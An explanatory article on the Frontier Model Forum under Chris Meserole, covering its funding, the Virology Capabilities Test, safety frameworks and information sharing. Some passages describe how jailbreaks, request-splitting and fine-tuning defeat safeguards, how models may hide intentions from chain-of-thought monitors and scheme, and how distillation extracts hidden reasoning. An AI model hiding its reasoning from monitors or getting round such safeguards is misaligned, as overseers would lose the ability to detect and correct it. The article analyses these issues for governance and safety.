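# Chris Meserole and the Frontier Model Forum

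## The October 2023 appointment and the AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit through which large American technology companies work together on the safety and security of their most capable AI models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Chris Meserole, who came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, became its first executive director in October 2023 and still runs it.

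A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. In its report on Meserole's appointment, Reuters (2023) described the Forum's subject as models more advanced than any then in existence. The Forum now applies a looser test when it decides which companies can join. A model counts if it outperforms, on standard benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities, every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. The aim, according to the Forum's *Our mission* page, is to admit companies that have something to contribute even if they don't currently hold the lead.

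The Forum has three mandates: to identify best practices for the safety and security of frontier models and support the development of standards, to advance the underlying science, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. Its main concern is large-scale harm to the public, including from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and from advanced cyberattacks. The founders' list in October 2023 had a fourth item, applying AI to society's biggest challenges, which the Forum has since dropped. In September 2024 the second mandate still included advancing "independent research" as well as the science of AI safety, but the current wording mentions only the science. The change may be only a copy-edit, though independence has been the hardest quality for the Forum's research fund to maintain.

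### Meserole's career and the joint announcement

At Brookings, Meserole directed the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative and was a fellow in the Foreign Policy programme. He has a background in computational social science and interpretable machine learning, the study of models whose workings people can inspect. Much of his published work dealt with how states misuse technology. He and Alina Polyakova wrote the Brookings policy brief *Exporting Digital Authoritarianism* (2019), which covers Russian and Chinese methods of digital surveillance and control and their spread to other countries.

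The Forum's *Meet Chris Meserole* also lists two projects that look closer to his present job. He co-led a group on recommendation algorithms and violent extremism for the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, another body that technology companies set up to deal with a shared safety problem. He also organised an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts on AI and national security, focused on safety and testing. The founding companies had hired a policy scholar with experience of industry consortia rather than a researcher from one of their own laboratories.

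The four companies announced the appointment on 25 October 2023 in a joint statement, which OpenAI published as *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). In it, Meserole said that powerful models held "enormous promise", but that realising it required a better understanding of how to develop and evaluate them safely. The companies also announced the AI Safety Fund, a research grant programme of more than $10 million, and released the Forum's first working-group paper. The paper gave a common definition of red teaming as a structured process of probing an AI system or product for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. AI developers had borrowed the term from the military and computer security and used it loosely.

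The statement also contained two promises. The first was a process for laboratories to tell each other about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities, which became the information-sharing agreement of March 2025. The second was an advisory board with "a range of perspectives and expertise", to be set up within months.

### Who controls and pays for the Forum

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce, rather than a 501(c)(3) charity. Its member companies fund it through fees, and an operating board of their representatives oversees Meserole. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six board members, one from each company, and four of them have "policy" or "global affairs" in their job titles. Microsoft's representative is its chief responsible AI officer, and Amazon's is a director at its cloud computing arm.

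The Forum's *Membership* page sets three conditions for joining. A company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must have a safety record, which means publicly acknowledging that such models pose risks to public safety and society, publishing guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, supporting outside research, and having a review process that can delay or suspend a model's deployment. It must also commit to taking part in the Forum's work and to at least three years of financial support. A company does not have to show that its review process has ever stopped a release. Amazon and Meta joined on these terms in May 2024. Meserole said he was "thrilled" to have them, and the Forum said that both had shown a record of building safety measures into their development process.

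The Forum is small, with reported operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. Administration made up between 35% and 42% of spending in those two years, which is high for a grant-maker but unsurprising for an organization that mainly holds meetings and produces papers.

The Forum also has a policy against lobbying, although US law lets a 501(c)(6) lobby without limit. Whether it keeps to the policy depends on how lobbying is defined. Mark Fagan, a Harvard Kennedy School lecturer who wrote a book on lobbying, told Fortune (2023) in the week of the launch that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count. By that standard the Forum lobbies. Its *Publications* page lists five written comments to US government bodies between September 2024 and March 2026, on subjects such as the national AI action plan and the security of AI agents,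 and testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026. US disclosure law defines lobbying more narrowly, exempting testimony to congressional committees and answers to published requests for comment. The Forum's claim that it does not lobby is therefore defensible, and its members have their own lobbyists in any case.

The advisory board almost certainly never came into being. In September 2024, eleven months after the joint statement, the Forum's website still said that a "global advisory board" of leaders from academia, civil society and elsewhere would inform its work. By September 2026 the Forum had removed that sentence. The annual report covers no board other than the operating board, and the Forum's list of news and publications, which goes back to its first day, has no announcement of advisers. Outside experts do take part in its working groups on particular subjects, and the Forum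 arranged for an independent panel to review one sensitive biology study before publication. Neither arrangement gives outsiders a say in strategy, which the founders had intended the board to do.

### The AI Safety Fund from 2023 to 2026

The fund's money came from the four founding companies and four philanthropic donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt (later lists name his organisation Schmidt Sciences instead) and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. According to a footnote in the announcement, Packard had not yet formally committed its share. The companies gave no breakdown by donor, so the proportion of company money is unknown.

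The companies said the fund would support researchers at universities, research institutes and startups, mainly to develop new evaluations of frontier models and new red-teaming techniques. They presented this as partly fulfilling a pledge they had made at the White House earlier in 2023 to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit that specialises in running collaborations between organisations, would administer the grants with help from a committee of independent experts, company experts and experienced grant-makers.

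Meridian began the first round in April 2024. It approached researchers directly rather than holding an open competition, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. It restricted the money to work on deployed models, which excludes models that a company is still training or uses only internally. Twelve recipients shared $4 million for work on biosafety evaluations, ways of addressing dangerous capabilities, and detecting deceptive behaviour by AI systems.

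The second round was open, and researchers submitted more than 100 proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The main call closed in January 2025. In June, Meridian announced that it was winding down, and the Forum took over the fund. The Forum made the awards in November 2025 and published them in December. Eleven recipients shared a little over $5.2 million. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, they include Apollo Research, for monitors that detect scheming by AI agents from their outward behaviour alone; the California Institute of Technology, for detecting a class of biological threats; and Morgan State University, for comparing people doing cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. The Forum described the selection as rigorous but did not name the reviewers, and it is unclear how much of the selection Meridian had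 done before it closed.

The Forum's figures for the fund do not obviously agree. The two rounds total just over $9.2 million, but Meserole wrote in his letter at the front of the annual report that "more than $10m" had been allocated through the fund. The same report later describes the fund as a $12 million initiative, and the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, as of August 2026, gives "$10 million+".

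The Forum has not published accounts for the fund, so reconciling these numbers takes guesswork. The simplest explanation is that donors eventually gave about $12 million (the founders had said in 2023 that they expected further contributions) and that $9.2 million of it went out in the two rounds. The remaining $0.8 million or more in Meserole's total would then have been spent outside the rounds. It may have gone to a laboratory study that the Forum is funding with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, to test whether a leading AI model helps novices complete a multi-step biology procedure better than the internet alone does. The Forum announced the study in *Latest from the FMF*, its June 2025 update on grant-making, and the annual report mentions "direct funding to grantees" alongside the fund. The money could also have covered Meridian's administrative costs, though few people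 would call those research funding.

If the fund held $12 million in total, at most $2.8 million remained after the second round. If it held only slightly more than $10 million, the remainder could be under $1 million. The Forum intends to spend what is left on narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks. As of August 2026, it listed no third round.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The fund's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a benchmark from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. It measures how well an AI model can help with practical problems in a virology laboratory, the kind a junior researcher would normally take to a more experienced colleague. Each question describes an experiment, often with a photograph or micrograph, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio left out material it judged too hazardous.

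*AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains the method. Sixty-eight virologists, averaging just under six years of experience, wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then gave the questions to non-experts with web access and removed those they could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with only text. For a human baseline, virologists answered subsets that matched their declared specialities.

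Those virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model when SecureBio published the results in April 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the experts on their own subsets of it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had already passed the median expert in February 2024, more than a year before anyone had a test that could show it.

It looks odd that experts scored 22% on a test that experts wrote. SecureBio's explanation is that the answer key records what several virologists agreed on, and that any one of them is worse than expected at guessing the consensus. Models train on the writing of the whole field, so they come closer to it. If so, a group of virologists would be a fairer comparison than a lone one. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with no part in the fund, seems to have agreed. In *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*, it records a $37,000 grant in March 2025 to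 measure how well experts do when they work together.

Scores on tests of dangerous capabilities have kept rising. TakeOverBench's tracker *Biological weapons development* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 48% in November 2025. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that it beat every expert who had taken the test, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had before it. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gave a still higher score two months later.

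| Test-taker | Date | VCT score | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert virologists, own speciality | 2025 | 22.1% | SecureBio |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 version | 33.6% | SecureBio |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 37.6% | SecureBio |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% | TakeOverBench |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | April 2026 | 52.0% | SecureBio |
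| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% | SecureBio |

Comparing the best models with individual experts is no longer informative, since those models outscore all of the experts. The raw score can still rise, but it is hard to tell how much, because SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the answer key, and some of those may be errors in the key. SecureBio also cautions that the test does not measure danger as such, because it covers standard methods that scientists use every day for beneficial research. A high score means that a model can give good troubleshooting advice. The study with Sentinel Bio addresses the separate question of whether that advice lets a novice succeed in the lab.

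The VCT grant was a success. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists the VCT among the three publicly described benchmarks that developers most commonly use to assess biological risk. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, quoted by TakeOverBench, describes the test as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". A funder without the Forum's connections might have struggled to get competing companies to run the same benchmark.

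### Company money and independent research

Those connections are also the main objection to the fund. Until mid-2025 a separate administrator, Meridian, managed it. The Forum called that management independent, although the plan had always included company experts on the advisory committee. Since then the Forum, whose board consists entirely of company employees, has managed the money that pays researchers to test those companies' products. The transfer notice, in a surviving copy of the AI Safety Fund's website, described the Forum's closeness to developers as a benefit that would help match research spending to emerging safety priorities.

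There is no sign that the companies have interfered with results. SecureBio published the VCT scores by name, though they were awkward for three of the four founders. Those companies' public models had matched or beaten expert virologists without anyone noticing, in Google's case for more than a year. SecureBio also tests unreleased models for OpenAI. It says it takes the company's suggestions on how to get the best performance out of a model but chooses its own methods.

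Influence over which questions get studied is a more realistic worry. Judging by their titles, all eleven projects in the second round concern what models can do, how people might misuse them, or technical ways to supervise them. None appears to examine the companies themselves, such as whether they follow their own safety policies. Publication is another weak point. In 2024 the fund promised to publish research outcomes on its website, but its second biology benchmark, the firm Nemesys Insights's set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, was still awaiting a review of information hazards when the Forum wrote its annual report. Caution is reasonable with such material, but it means outsiders cannot yet judge the work.

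The fund's size limits both the good it can do and the influence it can buy. Good Ventures, a foundation outside the Forum, lists in its *Grants Database* a single $4 million award to SecureBio for general support in November 2024, which equals the fund's entire first round. According to Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, the UK government's AI institute gave £27 million to 60 teams working on alignment in March 2026. That is roughly four times what the fund has paid out in both rounds. A researcher who dislikes the Forum's terms can seek funding elsewhere, and SecureBio would survive without the fund.

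Fagan, the Harvard lecturer, told Fortune that policymakers should guard against undue influence by a body like the Forum. "I don't believe it sits with the organization," he said of that responsibility. He was talking about legislation, three months before the fund existed, and the Forum maintains that it doesn't lobby. With research grants, no policymaker stands between the companies and the recipients. The outside check the founders proposed was the advisory board.

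## Risk thresholds and safety frameworks, 2024 to 2026

Most of the Forum's output is written guidance. By the end of July 2026 it had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, mostly about how to test a model for dangerous capabilities and what a company should do with the results. A company normally sets out its own approach in a frontier AI framework, a written plan for identifying, testing for and managing the most severe risks of its models. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks in late 2023, and METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, wrote an early primer on them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to writing a framework. Twelve had done so by April 2025, including all six Forum members, according to the Forum's introduction to its technical reports.

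### How the Forum writes its papers

One of the Forum's workstreams covers frontier AI frameworks and another covers AI and biology. Both bring together specialists from the member companies and outside experts. The biology group's bi-monthly meetings contributed to three briefs between December 2024 and May 2025, according to the Forum's annual report. The Forum publishes issue briefs first, then longer technical reports on how companies apply the ideas. Domain experts review the biology papers before publication because a paper on biological threats can itself draw attention to ways of causing harm, according to the Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* page.

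The Forum's early papers mostly defined terms. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (July 2024), which drew on interviews and workshops with members' safety experts, acknowledged that researchers had "little scientific consensus" to work from. By mid-2025 the Forum was comparing clauses from its members' frameworks and pointing out where they differed.

The Forum publishes what its participants can agree on. For example, evaluators often boost a model's performance with extra tools or training before testing it, and many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted developers to disclose publicly how they had done this. The consensus wasn't strong enough, so the Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) recommends sharing those details only with trusted experts and puts the call for public disclosure in a footnote.

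### The parts of a framework

The Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (November 2024) divides a company's safety framework into five parts. In the first, the company identifies severe risks and works out how someone might use a model to cause them. In the second, it sets thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which it must assess further or add safeguards, and explains why it chose them. The third part describes how and when the company will test models against the thresholds, for instance before deployment or each time capabilities have grown by some multiple. The fourth matches safeguards to thresholds. The fifth, on governance, covers who checks that the company follows the framework and how the company can change it.

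Everything else depends on one promise in the fourth part. If a model passes a threshold and the company lacks effective safeguards, the company commits to "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment" until it has them. The Forum said every framework then in existence contained this promise. It is much less firm on governance, where it says companies "may" list commitments that ensure internal compliance, "to the extent feasible".

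In November 2024 the Forum's members agreed that a framework should cover the risks of CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, but they had not agreed on AI systems that act autonomously. By June 2025 the Forum saw consensus emerging on that third risk, which included models that pursue aims nobody gave them and models that automate AI research. It reported that each member's framework covered at least two of the three risks.

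### Capability as a stand-in for risk

The most direct threshold would be a limit on risk itself, meaning the highest probability of a given amount of harm that the company will accept. Aviation regulators set limits like this, such as an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, because they have data on past failures. Companies could define the harm for AI too. The UK's National Risk Register, which the Forum cites, counts an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. But nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probability that AI will cause that much harm.

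The Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (February 2025) therefore considers substitutes. The easiest to measure is compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, but better algorithms now let developers reach dangerous capabilities with less, so the Forum recommends compute only as a first filter. A capability threshold specifies a potential model ability that would be unacceptable without safeguards, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. Developers can test for such abilities but may still miss how people would use the model after release. For this reason, Meta starts from the harm, writing out threat scenarios and asking whether its model would uniquely enable one of them.

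Most companies chose capability thresholds. In the Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025), these are the first step of a two-step test. If a model crosses an "enabling capability threshold", the company must decide whether the risk that remains with safeguards in place is low enough to continue training or to deploy. That judgement combines the capability results with the expected strength of the safeguards and society's ability to withstand an attack. Capability thresholds are therefore useful for skipping the risk estimate on models that are plainly too weak to matter, but someone still has to judge the risk of the others.

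Companies also have to decide what to compare the model with. One option is a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023. This is consistent, but a company that sticks to it may fall behind less careful rivals. The alternative is marginal risk, which is what the model adds to everything already available. If five companies in turn release models that each make an attack slightly easier than the previous model did, the attack ends up considerably easier than it was at the start, even though no single model added much. The Forum calls this "risk creep". It left the choice of baseline open, but seemed less neutral three months later. In its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), it asked the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to elaborate on marginal-risk methods in a planned standard for AI testing, and did not mention risk creep.

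### Biological misuse, from first test to disclosure

The biology briefs cover the whole sequence that a company follows with a new model, starting with the choice of tests. The Forum's December 2024 brief, *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, describes benchmarks, red teaming, and controlled studies. A benchmark, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a company can repeat on every model. A controlled study, like the one the Forum is funding with Sentinel Bio, measures what the model adds to other resources such as internet search. Companies run many of these tests before adding safeguards, to see what the model can do without them.

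The Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) covers how to combine such tests. A relative assessment compares the new model with ones the company has already evaluated. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, it is probably no more dangerous. A bottleneck assessment focuses on the steps in making a weapon that are hardest for a would-be attacker.

The company then compares the results with its threshold. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that all six members used variations on the same threshold, which a model crosses if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The variations matter a great deal, as the members' wording in May 2025 shows.

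| Company | Who gets the help | How much help | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Non-experts | "Material uplift" | Other public research and tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or technical background | "Significantly assist" | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | A low-resourced actor | "Significantly assist" | No baseline in the threshold |
| Meta | Small groups of low or moderate skill | Enough to succeed at complex workflows | Existing tools, including other frontier models |
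| Microsoft ("critical" level) | Low-skilled actors | "Significantly lowers the barriers" | Currently available tools and models |
| OpenAI ("high" level) | Novices with a basic technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools of 2021 |

A model that gives a novice far more help than the tools of 2021 did, but no more than a rival's model released last month, might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's. The Forum conceded that nobody had defined "significant" and that developers had to use their own judgement. It also said that no single test was likely to settle the matter and that it was unclear which combination of evidence would. The members therefore agree on which scenario to worry about, but much less on how to recognise it.

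A model that crosses the threshold needs safeguards. The Forum sorted these into five groups in July 2025, in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations*, and gave the weaknesses of each technique:

- Limiting what the model knows, for instance by filtering hazardous biology out of its training data. This can also remove knowledge that vaccine researchers need.
- Training the model to refuse. A jailbreak, meaning a reproducible technique that gets past safeguards, can defeat this, and so can further training by someone with access to the model.
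- Monitoring what users ask and what the model answers. Users can split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces or spread it over several accounts.
- Controlling access. Some members already released models in stages, but checking users' real identities was still only a proposal.
- Helping others to defend themselves, for example by sharing information with the companies that make DNA to order so that they can screen for dangerous sequences.

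Members' frameworks mentioned several of these techniques without specifying which ones suited biological risks. The Forum didn't recommend a combination either, because researchers were still working out how well each technique withstands attack.

Under the Forum's March 2025 disclosure tiers, the public gets the research question, the general method, the models tested, the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted experts, such as government agencies and other developers, also get full threat models, detailed methods and the reasoning that connects scores to risk. Exploitable weaknesses, training data and private test sets stay with the developer, the evaluator and sometimes the government. The Forum suggests sharing a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it or after a set period, such as 12 months.

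This is a sensible way to handle hazardous information, but it limits what outsiders can check. If a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may publish little more than an overall risk level. Some of the experts wanted more openness than usual when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability, so that outsiders could check the claim. But the detailed interpretation behind the claim belongs in the tier for trusted experts.

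The sequence also tests one model at a time. In July 2026 the Forum returned to biology with *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), which warned that an AI agent operating specialised biological software may have capabilities that are not apparent when a company evaluates either alone.

### Outside assessors and a model's written reasoning

Companies' own teams carry out both halves of the two-step test. The Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) gives outsiders a supporting role. They can confirm a company's work by rerunning its tests or checking whether the evidence supports its conclusions, which is most useful when a model falls just below a threshold. They can also attack the safeguards, supply expertise the company lacks, or apply their own methods, as METR does for autonomous AI research and Apollo Research does for scheming.

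The company decides whether to invite third-party assessors, when, and how much they see. The Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need. It also says that sufficiently independent staff inside the company could do some of the open-ended testing, which stretches the meaning of "third party". The Forum is cautious because few organisations can do this work securely, and their methods differ so much that their results are hard to compare. Those are good reasons to train more assessors and agree on common methods, but they don't explain why the company under assessment should control the terms.

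Another way to check a model is to read its chain of thought, the step-by-step text that the most advanced models write before they answer. A person or another AI model can scan this text for signs of cheating or deception. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026), the Forum described this monitoring as valuable but fragile. It works best against harms that take complex reasoning, because current model designs can't reason at length without writing the steps down. It will miss harms that need little reasoning, and more advanced models may learn to hide their intentions.

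Developers can also accidentally destroy the ability to monitor a model through its written reasoning. If a company trains the reasoning to look good, the text may stop matching what the model does. The Forum therefore recommended that developers avoid this kind of training, use designs that need written reasoning, measure how monitorable each model is, and publish the scores where appropriate. It also recommended considering the scores during development, for instance by rejecting a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. In its papers, the Forum rarely asks members this directly to give up performance for safety. It added that other considerations could override its recommendations.

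OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that monitoring only a model's actions and final answers worked far worse than reading its reasoning, and that most leading reasoning models were "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators for developers to disclose, two on the quality of the reasoning text and two on how well monitoring works. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them disclosed all four. The paper also calls for third parties to have access to the reasoning. The Forum had declined to recommend public disclosure because it feared that developers would tidy up the text, but this objection is weaker when only a few assessors have access.

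### How firmly the thresholds bind

The company that writes a threshold also decides whether its model has crossed it, and can change the threshold. The February 2025 brief listed how to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold as an open question, and the later papers leave that decision to internal teams.

Some frameworks also made a developer's commitments conditional on what its competitors did. According to the Forum's June 2025 report, OpenAI could lower its safeguards if a rival had released a comparable model without comparable protection. It first had to confirm that this would not meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm, and it had to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic could reconsider its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols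 might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. A reasonable argument for such clauses is that safeguards on one model prevent little harm if an equally capable model is available without any. But the clauses also make the strength of each developer's commitments depend partly on its least careful competitor.

Independent comparisons show that companies use the word "framework" loosely. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found shared elements but also substantial differences. Nvidia and Cohere emphasised risks in particular fields of use rather than concentrating on catastrophe, and xAI and the start-up Magic relied on numerical benchmark scores far more than most. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most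 detailed available, with a reporting standard called STREAM. Each report contained useful details that the other two lacked, so each company could have disclosed more by following its rivals' examples.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies a stricter standard, assessing 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Forum argues that AI developers have no long record of failures from which to calculate probabilities, and that they must plan for deliberate misuse more than an aircraft maker does. That is a fair defence of the lack of probability estimates, but a company does not need failure data to state who can stop a release or what happens if managers ignore the framework.

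### Standards and state laws

The Forum argued that the field has to find out what works and describe it consistently before anyone can sensibly require it. It presented its technical reports as a record of current practice that would help others write standards. It also argued that harmonised frameworks would set clear expectations and let outsiders compare companies' assurances. The argument for waiting is strongest for testing methods. For example, a 2025 rule that compared models with individual experts on the Virology Capabilities Test would already be out of date.

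The obvious objection is that the documented practice is largely the members' own, so a standard that codifies it would require little that they don't already do. The Forum has been pressing for such a standard. In its September 2025 comment, it urged NIST to draw on the Forum's reports for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI, and then to feed that guidance into international standards.

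In June 2026 the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) invited industry, government, academia and civil society to join INCITS 594, a project to develop a US standard framework for managing the risks unique to frontier AI. INCITS is an ANSI-accredited committee for information technology standards. Meserole said in ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that the standard would ensure that risk management "keeps pace with the technology itself". ANSI also listed him as moderator of a session on the subject at its July summit. Open participation partly addresses the objection about members' influence, if people outside the industry have the time and money to take part.

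Legislators acted before a standard was in place. By August 2026 three states had enacted laws on frontier AI frameworks, according to ARI (2026), an advocacy group. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks, and a similar Illinois law starts at the same time, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Companies that once published frameworks voluntarily now have a legal duty to do so, but that duty doesn't by itself make vague thresholds precise.

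The companies' thresholds are vague, but they are public. ARI wrote that the Trump administration, by contrast, was regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria".

An Illinois law may put the most pressure on the Forum's sequence. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors will need criteria, and if INCITS 594 isn't ready by then, they may have to rely on the companies' own frameworks.

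## Information sharing and cyber risk, 2025 and 2026

In October 2023, the Forum's founders promised a process for sharing information. On 28 March 2025, the Forum announced that all six of its members had signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement.

### The agreement and antitrust law

The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information that members can exchange. Vulnerabilities are flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function, such as a working jailbreak. Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate a model. For example, a member might share the digital traces of a group that attempted a break-in. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone develop a CBRN weapon.

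Before the agreement, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats it had detected, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. Anyone could read those publications, but the agreement gave members a way to exchange material they would not publish.

The agreement took about a year of work with members' technical experts and lawyers, partly because the signatories are competitors. US antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that restrain trade, and courts can treat an exchange of commercially sensitive information as evidence of such an agreement. Safety information is often commercially sensitive. A company that warns its rivals about its next model's ability to find software flaws also tells them roughly how good that model is. If the rivals then held back their own releases, a regulator might suspect that the companies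 had agreed to do so.

A private contract can't exempt its signatories from the law, so the Forum relies on limits on what members share and how they use it. Its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety or security. They include designing evaluations, improving defences against known attacks and preparing for incidents. Members may also use shared information in developing their models, for instance to generate training data that fixes a known safety gap. That use is the hardest to police, because an engineer who learns what a rival's model can do will still know it when working on something else.

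### What members have shared

In February 2026 the Forum reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. According to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should answer biology and cybersecurity questions that could serve good or bad purposes, along with datasets for testing them. In May it added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

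Outsiders cannot check any of this because the exchanges are confidential, and the Forum has not said how many there were, which companies contributed or which safeguards changed as a result. Sharing is voluntary, so a member could sign the agreement and receive what others send without contributing anything.

The Forum has good reasons for keeping the content secret. A collection of working jailbreaks would be very useful to attackers, and the Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* page gives this kind of hazard as the reason experts review everything the Forum publishes on the subject. Companies also share less if they fear losing a competitive advantage or facing penalties and lawsuits. But these reasons don't apply to totals. The Forum could publish how many vulnerabilities members exchanged in a year, and how many led to a fix, without revealing any techniques or naming a company.

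The Forum also wants to extend the agreement beyond its members. In February it planned a pilot with outside parties, starting with other frontier developers, and it was still working on this in May. Apparently none had joined by the end of July 2026. The *FMF Information Sharing* page named no outside participant in late June, and the Forum's list of publications and news, which ran to 31 July, contained no announcement. Meserole's June testimony to a House subcommittee, *The AI Security Landscape*, cited the sharing mechanism as an achievement and named only the six member firms. A pilot could have started without an announcement, though a company that joined would have had good reason to publicize it.

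### Adversarial distillation

The most specific public account of members using the channel concerns the copying of their models. On 6 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet announced that they would share information about Chinese-linked industrial espionage through the Forum, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). Its publisher, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, called the plan a strong first step. The announcement described what the companies intended to do, so it does not show that the sharing has caught anyone.

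Six weeks earlier, the Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) had explained the method that worried them. In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and some licences let others do it too. Distillation becomes adversarial when someone collects the outputs covertly or against the developer's terms of use.

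The student model learns only what the teacher's outputs contain. Someone who wants a good coding model will collect many coding solutions and very few refusals. The resulting model codes well but has picked up little, if any, of the teacher's safety training.

A model's written reasoning is especially valuable to copiers because it shows how the model reached its answer. Developers usually hide the full text, so copiers try to get the model to reveal it, to correct reasoning that they supply, or to explain in detail how it grades other answers. They mostly target scientific reasoning, coding with tools, work with images and diagrams, and general problem-solving. Honest users make similar requests, so a company looking only at its own traffic may not notice anything wrong. Sharing information should help if the same group is collecting outputs from several companies.

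Members' safety concerns and commercial interests overlap most on distillation, because a distilled model may lack safeguards and is also a cheap competitor. In its brief, the Forum made only the safety argument, named no country or company, and stressed that it did not want to discourage legitimate use. FDD was mainly concerned with the theft of American companies' property. Antitrust law matters more for distillation than for jailbreaks. Companies can fairly safely warn each other about suspicious accounts, but an agreement on which customers to refuse might look like a boycott.

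*AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that industry defences are necessary but insufficient, and supports targeted government intervention. It notes that large-scale distillation still takes substantial computing power, which export controls can restrict. The Forum has no comparable tool and can only help its members detect copying sooner.

### Sharing, reporting and response

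Information sharing means telling competitors about a problem, incident reporting means telling a government, and incident response means fixing it. In its May brief, the Forum complained that people often treat the three as the same thing, and compared them as follows.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Learning from each other and preventing harm | Keeping authorities aware of what has happened | Containing the problem and repairing the damage |
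| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | Immediately, once someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Between all participants | Usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
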